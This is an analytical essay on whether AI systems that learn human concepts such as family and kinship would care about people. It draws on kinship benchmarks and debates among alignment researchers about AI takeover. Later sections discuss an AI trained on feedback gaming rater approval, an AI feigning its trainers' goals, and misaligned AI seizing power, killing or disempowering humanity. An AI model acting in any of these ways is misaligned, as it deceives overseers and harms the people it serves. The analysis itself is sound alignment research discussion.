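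However, there are many ways to satisfy people's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish, so humanity dies out the first time somebody wishes for it. They imagine another that satisfies people's spite as well as their love, and a third that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In the discussion of his 2023 essay, Soares also asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. The baby presumably has no view. Someone has to decide when a young person's wishes should prevail, and societies set that age differently, so the appeal to preferences still depends on a social category.

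A small error in an AI's idea of a good life could also have a terrible result. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiments, an AI shares every human value except the love of novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI in time.

### Keeping a family together

Suppose an AI has to house people from two neighbouring societies in small shelters after a flood, and has been told to keep families together. In the hill villages, a child's family is the father, the mother and their other children. In the lake villages, it is the mother, her children and her brothers, while the father belongs to his own mother's household. If one place is left beside a child and her mother, it should go to the father in a hill family and to the mother's brother in a lake family.

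Each definition groups together some people whom the other separates, but an AI that knew who everyone's parents were could apply either. If it didn't know the local rule, it could ask the villagers or find out who usually lives and eats together. A category can therefore vary between societies and still be learnable, but it would be a mistake to use one society's version everywhere.

Language models can already learn some local categories well. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) tests them on forms of address, kinship and customs in Bangladesh. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 92 per cent on kinship, while LLaMA 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 32 per cent.

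Using a category in practice can be harder than recognizing it in a test. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Each prompt specified the exact relationship, such as a father's elder brother, whom Hindi speakers call *tau*. The best model used an acceptable term 72 per cent of the time.

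Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, used an acceptable term in only 36 per cent of its messages, but it chose the right term from four options 91 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that the model knew the terms and failed to use them. The multiple-choice questions showed the terms, so the model didn't have to recall or spell them, and the wrong options weren't deliberately chosen to be close relatives of the right one.

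Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. In Hindi, the models did 43 percentage points better with relatives on the father's side than with the corresponding ones on the mother's side. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used *dadiji*, a term for a father's mother, for a mother's mother. The difference was only 4 points in Korean. It was 9 points in Tamil, where most of the paired relatives share a term, so a small difference means little. A similar pattern of error could put a lake child in the wrong shelter, which would do more harm than the wrong word on a birthday card.

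Knowing both rules is not enough if a hill man has married a lake woman. If the shelter has one place left beside their daughter and her mother, hill custom gives it to the girl's father and lake custom gives it to her mother's brother. Neither custom is wrong about the facts. If there is a larger shelter, the AI should probably use that. Otherwise, it could follow the custom of the village where the family lives, or ask the parents or the girl. But each of these options means deciding whose view counts, and the parents may disagree or the girl may be too young to decide.

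A human official would face the same choice, but officials in different places can decide differently. A single AI that assigned housing to millions of families could impose one society's definition on all of them.

The AI might sometimes manage without any definition of family. If the girl is miserable without her uncle, an AI that understood what was bad for her would have a reason to keep them together, whatever it called him. This understanding would help less with duties, because she may hardly know the uncle who, by lake custom, must provide for her if her mother dies. The fourth premise is therefore right about such duties, but an AI could keep the girl safe, and often happy, without sharing either society's idea of a family.

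### Understanding people without caring about them

Concepts determine how we categorize the world, but what we are motivated to do depends on our instincts. A swindler, for example, may understand trust, loyalty and family ties very well. In a comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader pointed out that humans have concepts of both egoism and altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic.

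People living in human society have some reason to care about others as well as understand them. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares observes that people can often detect someone who wants to make deals but doesn't care about the other party, and that such dealmakers do less well. So real concern is useful as long as others can check it. An AI might not face the same pressure if it could show all the usual signs of concern and nobody could inspect its motives.

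Training can also attach an AI's goal to something that merely accompanies what its developers want. An essay that Wentworth discussed on LessWrong in December 2021 gives the example of human values and what people say about values. An AI that could form an abstraction of one could probably do the same for the other. If it is trained on people's feedback, it will tend to score better by aiming at what they say.

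Suppose people rate 1,000 of an AI's actions and misjudge 50 of them. An AI that aimed at what was good for people would get poor ratings for some of its best choices, while an AI that aimed at approval would choose whatever the raters preferred. Training would favour the second AI, even if both understood equally well what was good for people. After the flood, the second AI might find it easier to persuade families to say they were satisfied than to keep them together.

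An accurate concept might even make deception easier. An AI with some other goal would have to know what its trainers wanted before it could pretend to want the same thing, and the essay suggests that it could learn this more easily if the concept were natural. One reader concluded the opposite, that if the right concept is easy to learn, training is more likely to make it the AI's real goal. Both effects are plausible, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't predict which is larger.

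Even a goal attached to the right concept could fail if the AI's version of that concept matched ours only in familiar cases, as happens with image classifiers. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this worry to Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that has led some people to think training can find a fairly general concept of goodness. The model's concept might match ours in a very large number of situations but differ when a powerful system searched for the best possible outcome.

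Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers don't need AI systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He worries less about such optimization in systems of intermediate ability, which he thinks matter most for making later AI safe. An AI that assigns shelter places during the flood, for example, needs only a workable idea of a family, but one that redesigned a whole society around families would need a far more exact idea.

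### Whether slight care would be enough

Some researchers hope that an AI that seized power would spare us even if it cared about us only slightly. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay such an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Such a delay would probably reduce the resources it could eventually control by less than a billionth.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his exchange with Soares about *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that AI systems might care a little about what people want. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks we would collectively spend well over a millionth of our resources on it. This kindness evolved without anyone deliberately trying to produce it, whereas AI systems learn to imitate people and their developers reward them for seeming kind. He therefore saw no good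 reason to be confident that their kindness would be a million times weaker than ours. He also argued that small amounts of kindness use so few resources that there would be hardly any pressure to remove them.

Soares accepted that an AI might care slightly about satisfying people's preferences in some sense, but doubted it would be the sense we want. He also doubted that humans have the kindness Christiano described. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if he could instead spend the money helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expected that people who met a young alien civilization would likewise teach it about friendship instead of satisfying its preferences.

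In their later supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort its care for us. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the insect larvae that eat animals alive, if they could. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit us to suit its other preferences. The argument is serious because an AI could genuinely care about us and the result could still be terrible for us.

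Christiano answered that people who tried to help a weaker species, and found that it hated the help, would normally try something else. He thought an AI could notice that people don't want to die without first working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares replied that people might approve of every small change and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. After the exchange, he thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them, though he would say only that the chance was at least 1 in 1,000.

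Christiano's answer seems strong against the claim that an AI would kill people while trying to help them, because few human wishes are as common or as easy to detect as the wish to stay alive. It is weaker against gradual change, because an AI that changed the world slowly could also change what people object to.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that an AI would keep caring about the people who happen to exist. After long reflection, he thought, it might care about all possible minds, or about some idealized version of a human being. Christiano did not believe that people who reflected for a long time would lose 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. Someone else argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself if it could predict that the changes would horrify it. Habryka replied that the changes might seem fine to the AI and still horrify us.

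These failures depend on how an AI decides who counts as a person, which changes a person can survive, and which preferences matter, not on how it classifies uncles, castes or ethnic groups. An AI could know every kinship system and still fail in these ways, and it might avoid these failures even if it misclassified uncles. Cross-cultural differences in kinship are therefore poor evidence about this danger.

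An AI might also understand exactly what we want and still not spend resources on it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1 per cent of their money on apples. Unless they want variety, they buy only peaches.

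A comment on Redwood Research's copy of the essay offers some illustrative numbers. Suppose an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. Sparing eight billion people is then worth

8,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 8 million stars

This AI would readily give up our solar system to spare us. But it would not give up a galaxy of 100 billion stars to do so, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of everything within its reach.

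Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large those resources are. He thinks that even people inclined to add up costs and benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on earth to gain a galaxy. One critic answered that this indifference to scale may be a human trait, and that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to have it because such indifference would damage many of its other abilities.

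Nobody has much evidence about which kind of care an AI would have, so estimates vary. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that AI systems would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. The reader who suggested the numbers about stars saw only about a 1 per cent chance that training would produce enough care to spare us. Greenblatt also thinks that slight care would do little to prevent killings during the takeover itself. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about half of all people to die from all causes combined, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

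An AI that cared slightly about people might also be slightly cruel to them. A participant in the 2023 discussion asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its preferences to protecting the weak might not devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with our own. He was arguing only against the claim that it would be indifferent to us.

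People could survive and still have no control over their future. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an AI with slight concern for human welfare might well produce a world in which people live comfortably but never regain power. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano, lecturing in Toronto that November, called a takeover "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", even if nobody died. Most people presumably want to govern themselves, so an AI that took their preferences seriously would have a reason to give power back. Doing so would take far more than a billionth of its resources.
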